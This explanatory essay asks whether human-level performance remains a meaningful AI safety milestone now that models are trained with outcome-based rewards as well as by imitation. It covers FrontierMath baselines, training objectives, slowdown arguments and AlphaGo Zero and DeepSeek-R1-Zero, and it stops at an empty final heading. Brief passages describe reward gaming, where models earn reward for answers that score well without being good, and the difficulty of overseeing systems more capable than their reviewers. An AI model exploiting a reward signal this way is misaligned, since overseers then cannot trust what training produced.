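# Is human-level performance still a meaningful benchmark for AI safety when systems are trained to solve problems rather than imitate people?

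## What "human level" means and how models are trained

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs as well as people do. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies have long treated it as the field's main milestone, often calling it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much safety planning depends on when it will arrive and what will follow.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned by predicting text that people had written, so human level seemed a natural point for their progress to slow. Developers now also train them on text that other models wrote, and by setting them problems and rewarding correct answers, however the model finds them. Some argue that this removes any reason to expect a pause at human level. A common reply is that training had stopped being plain imitation years earlier. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what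 "human level" means and what training rewards.

### Which people, how much time, which tasks

"Human level" means performance equal to that of a specified group of people on a specified task or range of tasks. Without both, the term has no definite meaning. The group might be average adults, experts, the best person or a team, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to questions that challenge Fields Medal winners. The research organisation Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to find out what score counts as human-level, and reported the results in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. On the same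 problems, o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have long since overtaken, solved five, or 22%. Each of those five was also solved by at least one team.

Did o4-mini perform at human level?

| Human yardstick | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the teams' scores | 13% | 22% |
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Upper end of the teams' scores | 26% | 22% |
| Problems that at least one team solved | about 35% | 22% |
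| Average team, after adjusting to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty | about 30% | about 37% |
| At least one team, after the same adjustment | 52% | about 37% |

Every row has a flaw. The average understates human performance, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it overstates human performance, because people get eight attempts and the model gets one. The adjustment for difficulty is also unreliable, since it gives o4-mini a score of 37% when the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI guessed that humans would score somewhere between 30% and 50% on the full benchmark, which is a wide range for a baseline.

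The figure also depends on how long people have to work. The model took roughly 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one, and Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time. The organisers also chose problems to suit the participants, because no mathematician is proficient in every field that FrontierMath covers. Epoch AI thought the models were very likely already ahead if the goal was to test knowledge and reasoning together across the whole set.

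Published definitions of AGI differ in which people they use as the standard and how they treat breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a lower standard, roughly the median individual's performance on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale with several levels in 2023. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale rates breadth separately, as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that two categories are too few and proposed five.

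Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at the top of the range. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, which would otherwise raise the human standard over time. In the extreme case, people could "match" a superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. They also point out that current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will be far above it on many of them. A machine is therefore unlikely to be level with people on all tasks at the same time.

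### What each stage of training rewards

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, written $\theta$ below. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes $\theta$ using a signal that one output is better than another. Each stage of training has its own source for that signal, called the teacher here.

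*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, includes a maths problem simple enough to follow through all of them, which is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The answer is 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77.

Pretraining comes first and consumes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns to predict each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it, by minimising

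$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

This quantity shrinks as the model gives more probability to whatever actually comes next in the text. The model therefore learns from human text, including its mistakes. Suppose the corpus contains a forum post whose author counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78. Training on that post pushes the model towards 78 in that context, just as a correct post pushes it towards 77, because the formula doesn't check the addition. This stage produces the base model, which might not answer at all when given only the question. Lambert gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common in text.

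Fine-tuning on demonstrations deals with that. People write model answers to a range of prompts, and training applies the same objective to the answer $y$, given the prompt $x$:

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Fine-tuning on demonstrations also trains the model on human text, but here people write the text for that purpose. If the demonstrator lists the eight primes and adds them from left to right, the model scores better the more probability it assigns to that wording. Someone else might pair 3 with 17 and 7 with 13 to make the sum easier. That method is equally correct, but the objective measures only how well the model predicts the demonstrator's text, not whether an answer is correct. Pretraining on human writing and fine-tuning on human demonstrations are both imitation in the strict sense of training a model to reproduce or predict what people wrote or did.

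Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces its own outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains against the reward model's score $r$:

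$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the stage. The second term measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Developers include this term because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard to maximize its score will find answers that score well without being good.

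The model therefore learns from human ratings. Suppose raters compare two answers to the prime problem, one a friendly, well-laid-out explanation that ends in 78 and the other a bare "77". Raters who check the sum will pick the second. If they don't check, the training signal favours the first. The method does produce answers that people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result measures preference, so it reflects correctness only as far as raters noticed it and cared about it.

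Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the rating with a check. Papers usually call it RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its simplest objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[v(x,y)], \qquad v = 1 \text{ if the answer passes, } 0 \text{ if it fails.}$$

The check $v$ is the verifier. For the prime problem, a few lines of code extract the model's final answer and compare it with 77. For a programming task, the verifier can be a set of unit tests, and for a mathematical proof, a proof checker. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems.

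Epoch AI explains in an essay on reasoning models that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, the reward for a problem depended on the answer and not on the intermediate steps. A solution that omits 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime also comes to 77, so it earns the full reward. A sound solution that no person would have thought to write earns the full reward too.

Training works by comparing attempts at the same problem, so a problem is no use if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, often in 20% to 80% of attempts. The prime sum would presumably be too easy for any recent model to be worth including. Many developers also drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model. Without that penalty,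 the model can move further from the behavior it learned by imitation, though researchers disagree about whether it gains new abilities or only uses old ones more reliably.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, has no fixed place in this sequence. Models write new problems, answer them, stand in for human raters and filter other models' output. When one model trains on the outputs of another, the practice is called distillation, and its basic objective will look familiar:

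$$-\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

This is the demonstration objective, except that another model, the teacher, wrote the answer $\hat{y}$. In a richer version, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If, after "58 + 19 =", the teacher gives 98% to 77 and 1% to 78, the student learns to give the same probabilities. Both versions reward agreement with the teacher. Correctness affects training only if someone filters the teacher's answers first, which is common. For example, once a verifier has accepted a solution to the prime problem, the full working can serve as a demonstration for the next model.

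According to Lambert, AI models have only partly replaced people as a source of training data. For fine-tuning, answers from strong models have largely replaced human ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The shift is less settled for preference data. A human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine one less than a cent, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also remain the source of most benchmarks and of the reference answers used for grading.

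In practice, developers combine these methods. According to Lambert, DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning a base model on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, which came largely from an earlier RL-trained version, and then running a long stage of outcome-based reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 filtered samples and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiers with preference-based rewards. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, for instance in maths or coding, and distilling them into a single model. It makes little sense to ask whether the finished model "imitates people" or "solves problems", since its training rewarded both at different stages. Reinforcement learning's share of training has grown, though. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, at a time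 when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes reinforcement learning as an essential part of frontier training.

### Four jobs for one phrase

People who argue about human level often want different things from it, and four uses recur.

First, "human level" can mean a point where progress changes speed. Genewein and colleagues ask whether AI will soon plateau near human intelligence or pass it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, includes "no human ceiling" among its five planning assumptions, meaning that capabilities will not stop advancing once they equal those of the most capable humans. It also allows that progress might speed up if AI systems can do AI research.

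Others treat human level as a danger line. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes systems that compete with average people, systems that compete with experts and systems beyond both, and it argues that society should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence altogether. A danger line should depend on what a system could do to the world, and a high average score across ordinary tasks is at best a rough guide to that.

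A third use of "human level" concerns supervision. Training and monitoring both need a person or system that can tell good behaviour from bad. Some outputs are easy to check, such as the claim that the primes below 20 sum to 77, but hardly anyone can check a research-level proof in an afternoon. Google DeepMind's strategy therefore includes work on oversight that would still function when systems are more capable than their overseers. The relevant human level here is that of the actual reviewers, given the time and tools they have.

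Finally, human level is used as a scale for measuring systems. *A Definition of AGI* turns it into a score from 0% to 100%, and the percentile scale of Morris and colleagues serves a similar purpose. Measuring systems this way requires a stable group of people to compare them with and a fair test, both of which the MIT competition suggests are hard to arrange. It doesn't require a theory about what happens when a system reaches the top of the scale.

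Human level can be a poor benchmark for one of these uses and still be a good one for another. Suppose outcome-based training carried a model from below the best mathematicians to well above them without slowing down. That would be strong evidence against human level as a point where progress changes speed, at least in mathematics. It would not show that people can supervise the model, and if anything, reviewers would become unable to check its work sooner. Or suppose a model could give serious help with a cyberattack while remaining worse than an average office worker at most office work. Broad human level would then be a poor threshold for danger, because the model became dangerous before reaching it, but it could still be a good way to measure progress on office work.

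## The case that human level is a real milestone

People who defend human level as a milestone mostly argue that progress will slow around that level, which could be true even if human intelligence is not an upper limit. They hold that models have improved quickly because people could already do what the models were learning to do, and so could supply text, demonstrations and corrections. On this view, that help runs out as the models catch up, and each further gain takes more work.

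### Imitation stops at its source

The simplest argument concerns imitation. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) compared ways of getting AI agents to behave as their users intend. They doubted that training agents to imitate people would stay competitive, because even a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source it is imitating". They wrote that imitators that did beat people typically did so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably.

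The mathematics of pretraining shows where the limit comes from. Let $p$ be the distribution of answers that people write and $P_\theta$ the model's distribution. The average training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log P_\theta(y)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The first part, $H(p)$, reflects how much people's answers vary, and training can't change it. The second measures how far the model differs from people, and it reaches zero only when the model matches them exactly. Suppose 70% of people who add up the primes below 20 get 77 and the other 30% get 78. A model that gives those answers the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A more accurate model, which gives 77 a probability of 99% and 78 a probability of 1%, has a loss of 1.39. Training would push the more accurate model towards the human error rate.

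A user can avoid this by always taking the model's most probable answer, which here is 77. That removes the inconsistency in human behaviour, much as Leike and colleagues described. It doesn't help when most people get the answer wrong, and it offers no obvious way to reach answers that nobody has found.

An imitator might not even reach the level of the people it imitates. Leike and colleagues pointed out that a person may solve a problem by drawing an analogy with another field, and that little of this thinking shows in the person's actions. A model that learns only from the actions would have to guess the rest of the reasoning.

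They were writing about agents that learn only by imitation, before chatbots took their present form, and the limit was one of their reasons for preferring reinforcement learning with a reward model, as in RLHF. They hoped for more results like Move 37, a winning move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. Their argument applies to the imitation stages of training current models, but leaves open whether the limit holds for the other stages.

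In another version of the argument, better methods may come later, but progress still pauses first. With enough computing power, a model might represent a human mind quite accurately while the world remains far too complicated for it. A learning method could then be good enough to copy human reasoning but too weak to produce equally good reasoning from scratch. Such systems could automate a great deal of work but lack something that people use to make discoveries, and progress would stall until someone supplied the missing part. It is unclear how long that would take, but the pause could be short if the systems ran faster than people and in large numbers, because they might find the missing part themselves.

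### Copying is cheaper than discovering

Some writers infer that AI has a "soft cap" at roughly human ability, beyond which further gains become much harder but not impossible. Their reason is that learning an idea is easier than discovering it. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, for example, but very few people could have invented it. Human writing is a compressed record of what people have learned by observing the world and experimenting on it. A model that trains on this record gets the results without repeating the work. To go beyond the record, it has to collect its own evidence, which takes more time and money for each thing learned.

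One objection to the soft cap is that a company could run a thousand copies of an AI researcher. Defenders answer that a thousand copies cost far more than one and have to keep running for the discoveries to keep coming. Adding researchers may also not speed up discovery much if each experiment takes months. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejects the idea of the cap itself because he thinks a good enough predictor could work out what a person wiser than anyone in its training data would do.

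Estimates of training efficiency give the soft cap some support. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. One reason is easy to see. In pretraining, every token of text tells the model something. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it passed. If it passes with probability $q$, the average information in that result is

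$$-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. That comes to one bit when the model passes half the time and about 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred.

But this handicap applies at every level of ability. Reinforcement learning is just as inefficient for a model learning school arithmetic, so the figures show that learning without examples takes a lot of computing power, but not that it takes more at human level. That would require developers to run out of useful human examples at about the point where models match people. The evidence on computing requirements is also weak. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, has argued that a model needs roughly 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning to gain as much as it would from using 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on this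 are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord also gave a counterexample to the soft cap. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing a huge number of games against itself, and it passed human level without stopping there. Go suits this kind of learning unusually well because practice games are quick and the rules determine who won. The soft cap is more plausible in a field like medicine, where a single trial can take years.

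### What engineers lose when machines catch up

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers, Ng (2018) gave a reason for slower progress that does not depend on language models. When people are good at a task, they can help a team build a system to do it. They can label training examples and explain errors, for instance by working out how a listener knows that a recipe calls for "a pair of apples" when the system heard "a pear". Their performance also gives the team a target. If the system gets 10% of cases wrong and a person gets 2% wrong, at least eight percentage points of error are avoidable, and the team can choose its methods accordingly.

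Ng's medical example shows whose performance should count as human level. Suppose people with basic training misread 15% of a set of X-rays, junior doctors 10%, experienced doctors 5% and a small team of doctors 2%. Ng would take the team's 2% as human level, since the best achievable error rate can't be higher than that. While the system gets 40% wrong, it hardly matters whether a junior or an experienced doctor helps the engineers improve it. Once its error rate falls to 10%, it has caught up with the junior doctors, and the engineers get more help from the team.

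People can still help a system improve for a while after it surpasses their overall accuracy. Ng imagined a speech recogniser with an 8% error rate on recordings where people get 10% wrong. If it does better than people on noisy recordings but worse on very fast speech, people can still transcribe the fast speech for it. Improvement becomes harder when people can no longer easily find examples that the system clearly gets wrong. Ng concluded that "progress is usually slower on problems where machines already surpass human-level performance".

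He presented this as a rule of thumb, without measurements, and made up the figures in his examples for illustration. His account also suggests ways around the problem. Nobody can say which book is best to recommend to a stranger, but a bookshop's website can show people books and record what they buy. Similarly, a verifier for mathematics supplies the label, and the target is to get every problem right. But the verifier doesn't explain why an attempt failed, and people who couldn't have solved the problem may not be able to explain it either.

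### The human-quality ceiling

The most detailed case for a slowdown at human level is in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that expects progress to accelerate afterwards. Forethought asks whether a shortage of training data could stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster without much new hardware. It concludes that a shortage couldn't stop this, but finds two reasons to expect a delay.

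One reason concerns data quality. Forethought's "human-quality ceiling" is roughly the best training data developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have made. It might be an expert's step-by-step recording of how to design a machine-learning experiment, or an exercise in which a model has to rebuild complex software that human engineers wrote. A skilled undergraduate's demonstrations fall below the ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would be above it.

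Forethought argues that developers have so far improved their data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work. They filter out poor text and produce more text like the best of it. Lately they have also paid for expertise directly. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models for training. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has shifted from crowdsourced workers towards credentialed experts, and the startup Mechanize turns real software systems into training exercises. In each case the skill already existed, in someone's head or in a finished product, and the developer only had to extract it.

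Above the ceiling, developers can no longer extract data from experts, so they have to construct it. A model could think for a long time to produce a better demonstration than any it had seen, then train on it. AI systems would also have to design exercises that teach models to build better software than anyone has built. Forethought thinks both are possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build exercises that they can mark but couldn't complete, and a model's successful attempts at these are above the ceiling. Constructing data still takes more work and computing power than recording an expert.

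Many predictions of an intelligence explosion, including Forethought's own, extrapolate the yearly decline in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Better data may account for a large share of that decline. If so, and if better data become harder to get once AI systems are near human level, progress will be slower than these predictions imply.

Forethought expects the slowdown to happen only once, and illustrates the point with made-up numbers.

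| Step | Without the bottleneck | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Human level to somewhat superhuman | 4 months | 6 months |
| Somewhat superhuman to superintelligence | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| Total | 5 months | 7.5 months |

Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. In general, if step $k$ would have taken time $t_k$ and the lack of human data multiplies every step by the same factor $c$, then

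$$\frac{c\,t_{k+1}}{c\,t_k}=\frac{t_{k+1}}{t_k}.$$

Progress that would have accelerated without the bottleneck accelerates with it too.

The result depends on $c$ staying the same. Forethought expects it to, because neither step can draw on human data, and losing that data makes both harder to about the same degree. But $c$ might grow if answers became harder to check as systems moved further beyond people, since the method relies on easy checking. In Forethought's example, the second step would become slower than the first only if it took more than six times as long as it would have with human data, rather than one and a half times.

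Forethought also considers the opposite effect. Data may become steadily harder to improve as they approach the ceiling, in which case this difficulty would have been slowing progress for years, and past trends would already include it. Once systems passed the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing, and progress would accelerate more than those trends suggest. Forethought leans towards a sudden increase in difficulty at the ceiling, because extracting data and constructing them seem to be different kinds of work.

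Forethought itself raises the most important caveat. In many areas, data have already been getting close to the ceiling. If AI software progress hasn't slowed there, which Forethought finds plausible, the effect is probably small.

### The paradigm tax

Forethought's other reason for a delay concerns what happens when AI systems change the field they learned. Forethought defines parity with human researchers as the point where an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human staff. At that point, the AIs would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the people, but would need much more data to learn anything new. Current language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes.

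That weakness matters little when the relevant data exist. Models have learned about the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from the millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, there will be only a few papers about it, which won't be enough for a learner that needs thousands of varied examples. AI systems could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them again on new ones. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to make up for this the "paradigm tax".

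When human writing lacks examples of an idea, companies can have models generate many varied examples, or develop methods that learn from fewer. Forethought thinks that once models can master such ideas, this shortage too will have been a one-time delay and won't prevent later acceleration. Eventually AI systems should learn new techniques better than people do, since thousands of copies can practise at the same time.

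Forethought would be surprised if these delays together made the explosion take more than twice as long. It also stresses that the delays are relative to what would otherwise have happened, so overall progress could still speed up. In 2025, for example, the limited supply of good internet text held models back, but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

Forethought expects progress to start speeding up noticeably at roughly the point where AIs match humans in AI research. If AIs alone could do as much as the human staff alone, the two together could do far more, perhaps the equivalent of ten times the research labour. If half of research progress depends on labour and half on computing power, ten times the labour would speed up software progress by a factor of about $10^{0.5}\approx 3$, and Forethought estimates that AI progress overall would roughly double in speed. These numbers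 are very rough, but on this view human level could be a milestone for two opposite reasons. Data would become harder to improve just as research labour became plentiful.

Some critics expect a much longer delay. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, says AI research relies on many skills that each take experience to learn, such as running huge computing clusters or judging which experiments are worth doing. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. He thinks collecting it and learning how to use it could add several years. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for AI companies. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll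 just produce slop."

McIntyre's experience supports the idea that human expertise is still a major source of progress. Reed's objection is less closely tied to human level, because a lack of recorded experience would hold back a system well below human ability as well as one above it, and the remedy in both cases is to get that experience.

### What a slowdown would mean for safety

If progress slows near human level, researchers get more time to study systems that are roughly as capable as people before anyone builds far stronger ones. They could also use those systems in their research. Leike and colleagues suggested that agents trained by imitation might serve as "research assistants" on other alignment problems, even if imitation itself had no long-term future.

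How much time they would get depends on who is right about the delay. In Forethought's example it is two and a half months, two of them between human level and somewhat superhuman AI. That would allow more testing but leave very little time to write new laws. Reed's several years would make a much bigger difference.

High running costs could also give researchers more time. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed out that developers can get better results by using more computing power on each task. The first systems to do human-level work might then cost $10,000 an hour to run instead of $1, and few employers would use them. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw this as a chance to examine such systems, and to think about how to govern them, years before they became cheap. Human level matters here because companies decide how widely to use a system by comparing its price with a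 human wage.

None of this would make human-level systems safe. Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should also be aligned. But web text also records fraud, threats and manipulation, and a faithful imitator would learn those too. Ord considers training on human text lucky for safety because it gave models a detailed knowledge of human values that game-playing systems never had. He says it is still an open question whether that knowledge guides what the models do.

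A system with one person's abilities could also do more than one person can. Forethought expects AIs that match human researchers to be much faster and more numerous than those researchers, and the same would presumably be true of AIs used for crime. Forethought also expects progress to speed up once AIs reach parity in AI research, so safety researchers might have to study these systems while the companies that built them were improving them about twice as fast as before.

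## The case that problem-solving training makes human level unimportant

The reasons for expecting a slowdown near human level all concern what people contribute to training, such as text, demonstrations and corrections. Some researchers reply that models now learn a great deal without those contributions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Imitation ties a model's ability to human data.
2. An outcome-based reward depends on whether the model completed the task, and no person's performance enters into it.
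3. Developers increasingly train on outcome-based rewards and on data that models produce themselves.
4. So nothing in the training marks human level as a place to stop.

In the earlier example of the primes below 20, imitation pushed a model towards the 70% accuracy of the people it learned from. With an outcome-based reward, the model's expected reward is just its probability of answering 77:

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=P_\theta(77).$$

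This keeps rising until the model is right every time. The human figure of 70% isn't in the formula, so nothing special happens when the model goes from 69% to 71%.

The conclusion removes one reason to expect a pause, but there could be others, such as a shortage of hard problems or computing power.

### Two versions of the argument

David Silver, first author on DeepMind's AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the broadest version of the case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They describe an "era of simulation", when programs mastered games by trial and error, and an "era of human data", when language models gained much broader abilities but lost the capacity to discover things for themselves. They expect an "era of experience" next, in which agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

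Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but they doubt that imitation alone can go much further, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people already know. They suggest that an agent that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by running experiments, and an agent would have to do the same.

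Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action before anyone sees its consequences. If the expert undervalues a strategy, the agent cannot learn that it works. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep. People can still supply grounded rewards, for instance by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

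Proponents' main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proof system.

Matthew Barnett makes a narrower claim in a 2025 Epoch AI essay on reasoning models. He expects reinforcement learning to produce AI that is "narrowly superhuman" at what he calls pure reasoning tasks. For a task to qualify, the pretraining data must contain plenty of relevant information, and a program or a reliable model must be able to check solutions easily. Proving theorems meets both conditions, since a model can write many candidate proofs in parallel and a proof assistant can check each one. Teaching a robot arm to load a dishwasher doesn't meet both, because each attempt can take minutes and yields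 a single result.

Barnett estimated a roughly 3 in 5 chance that AI would surpass top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. He meant that an AI given 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement would succeed more often than any individual mathematician given the same time.

Barnett did not expect the same progress elsewhere. Instructions for video-editing software are easy to find online, but an editor's sense of whether a cut looks right is rarely written down, and feedback on it is slow and expensive. He thought most economically valuable work was more like video editing than mathematics, so he predicted that AI would outdo the best human reasoners while still struggling to operate ordinary office software.

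### Predicting human moves and winning at Go

The best controlled evidence for the argument comes from Go. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning, and in March 2016 a version beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and never saw a human game.

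AlphaGo Zero's neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. This search gives a new set of probabilities $\pi_a$, which usually favour much stronger moves because the program has looked ahead. The program plays the rest of the game against itself in the same way and records the result $z$ as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

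$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty for large parameter values. The second term has the same form as the imitation objective. AlphaGo Zero is learning by imitation too, but it imitates its own play after a search. As the network improves, the search improves as well, so there is always something better to imitate.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, using nearly the same objective but with the human player's move in place of the search probabilities. It correctly predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of self-play. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

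So the network that was better at predicting human moves was worse at winning. But the comparison is slightly unfair to imitation, because the human-trained network learned from amateur games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, faced a harder test against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and then used the same reinforcement learning method. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11, though some of that gap may have come from the hand-designed features that AlphaGo Master used.

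AlphaGo Master's record may be more relevant to language models. It had already beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so learning from people first did not limit it to human level.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. It rediscovered common human corner sequences and later favored new ones. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early. For part of its training, it was probably a strong player overall but lacked something that a beginner could have known.

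Quanta Magazine (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become" by freeing AI from its dependence on human knowledge. But AlphaGo Zero relied on its perfect knowledge of the rules to simulate play, and few real-world tasks come with a simulator that accurate. Its rating was 5,185 with search but 3,055 without it, slightly below the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion.

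### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied a similar idea to a language model. To train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the company started with a base model and skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The reward came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format.

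For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. Training then gave attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If we ignore the format reward and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are correct, the weights are 0.58 and −1.73. A correct answer therefore gets more weight when the model rarely produces it, regardless of how often people do.

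DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and used the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. DeepSeek reports that this was well above the average human competitor's score. An earlier version of DeepSeek's paper gave the single-answer score as 71.0%, the figure in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

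R1-Zero's responses also grew longer during training. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no demonstrations of either.

This is good evidence that a language model can improve a great deal without being shown worked solutions. It is weaker evidence that a model can pass human level, because people wrote the contest questions and know all the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't put a model beyond the best human contestants.

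R1-Zero also learned a lot from people before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Researchers still dispute whether that selection creates new abilities. Imitation helps because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, therefore recommends starting with imitation. He thinks a model can then surpass its teacher only by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's.

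As in Go, behaving more like a person and getting better results were partly separate goals in DeepSeek's work. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of examples of more conversational, human-like reasoning. The first intermediate version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. After further training, R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, but it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. DeepSeek also found that rewarding the model for sticking to one language slightly reduced its performance.

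### Learning from its own successes

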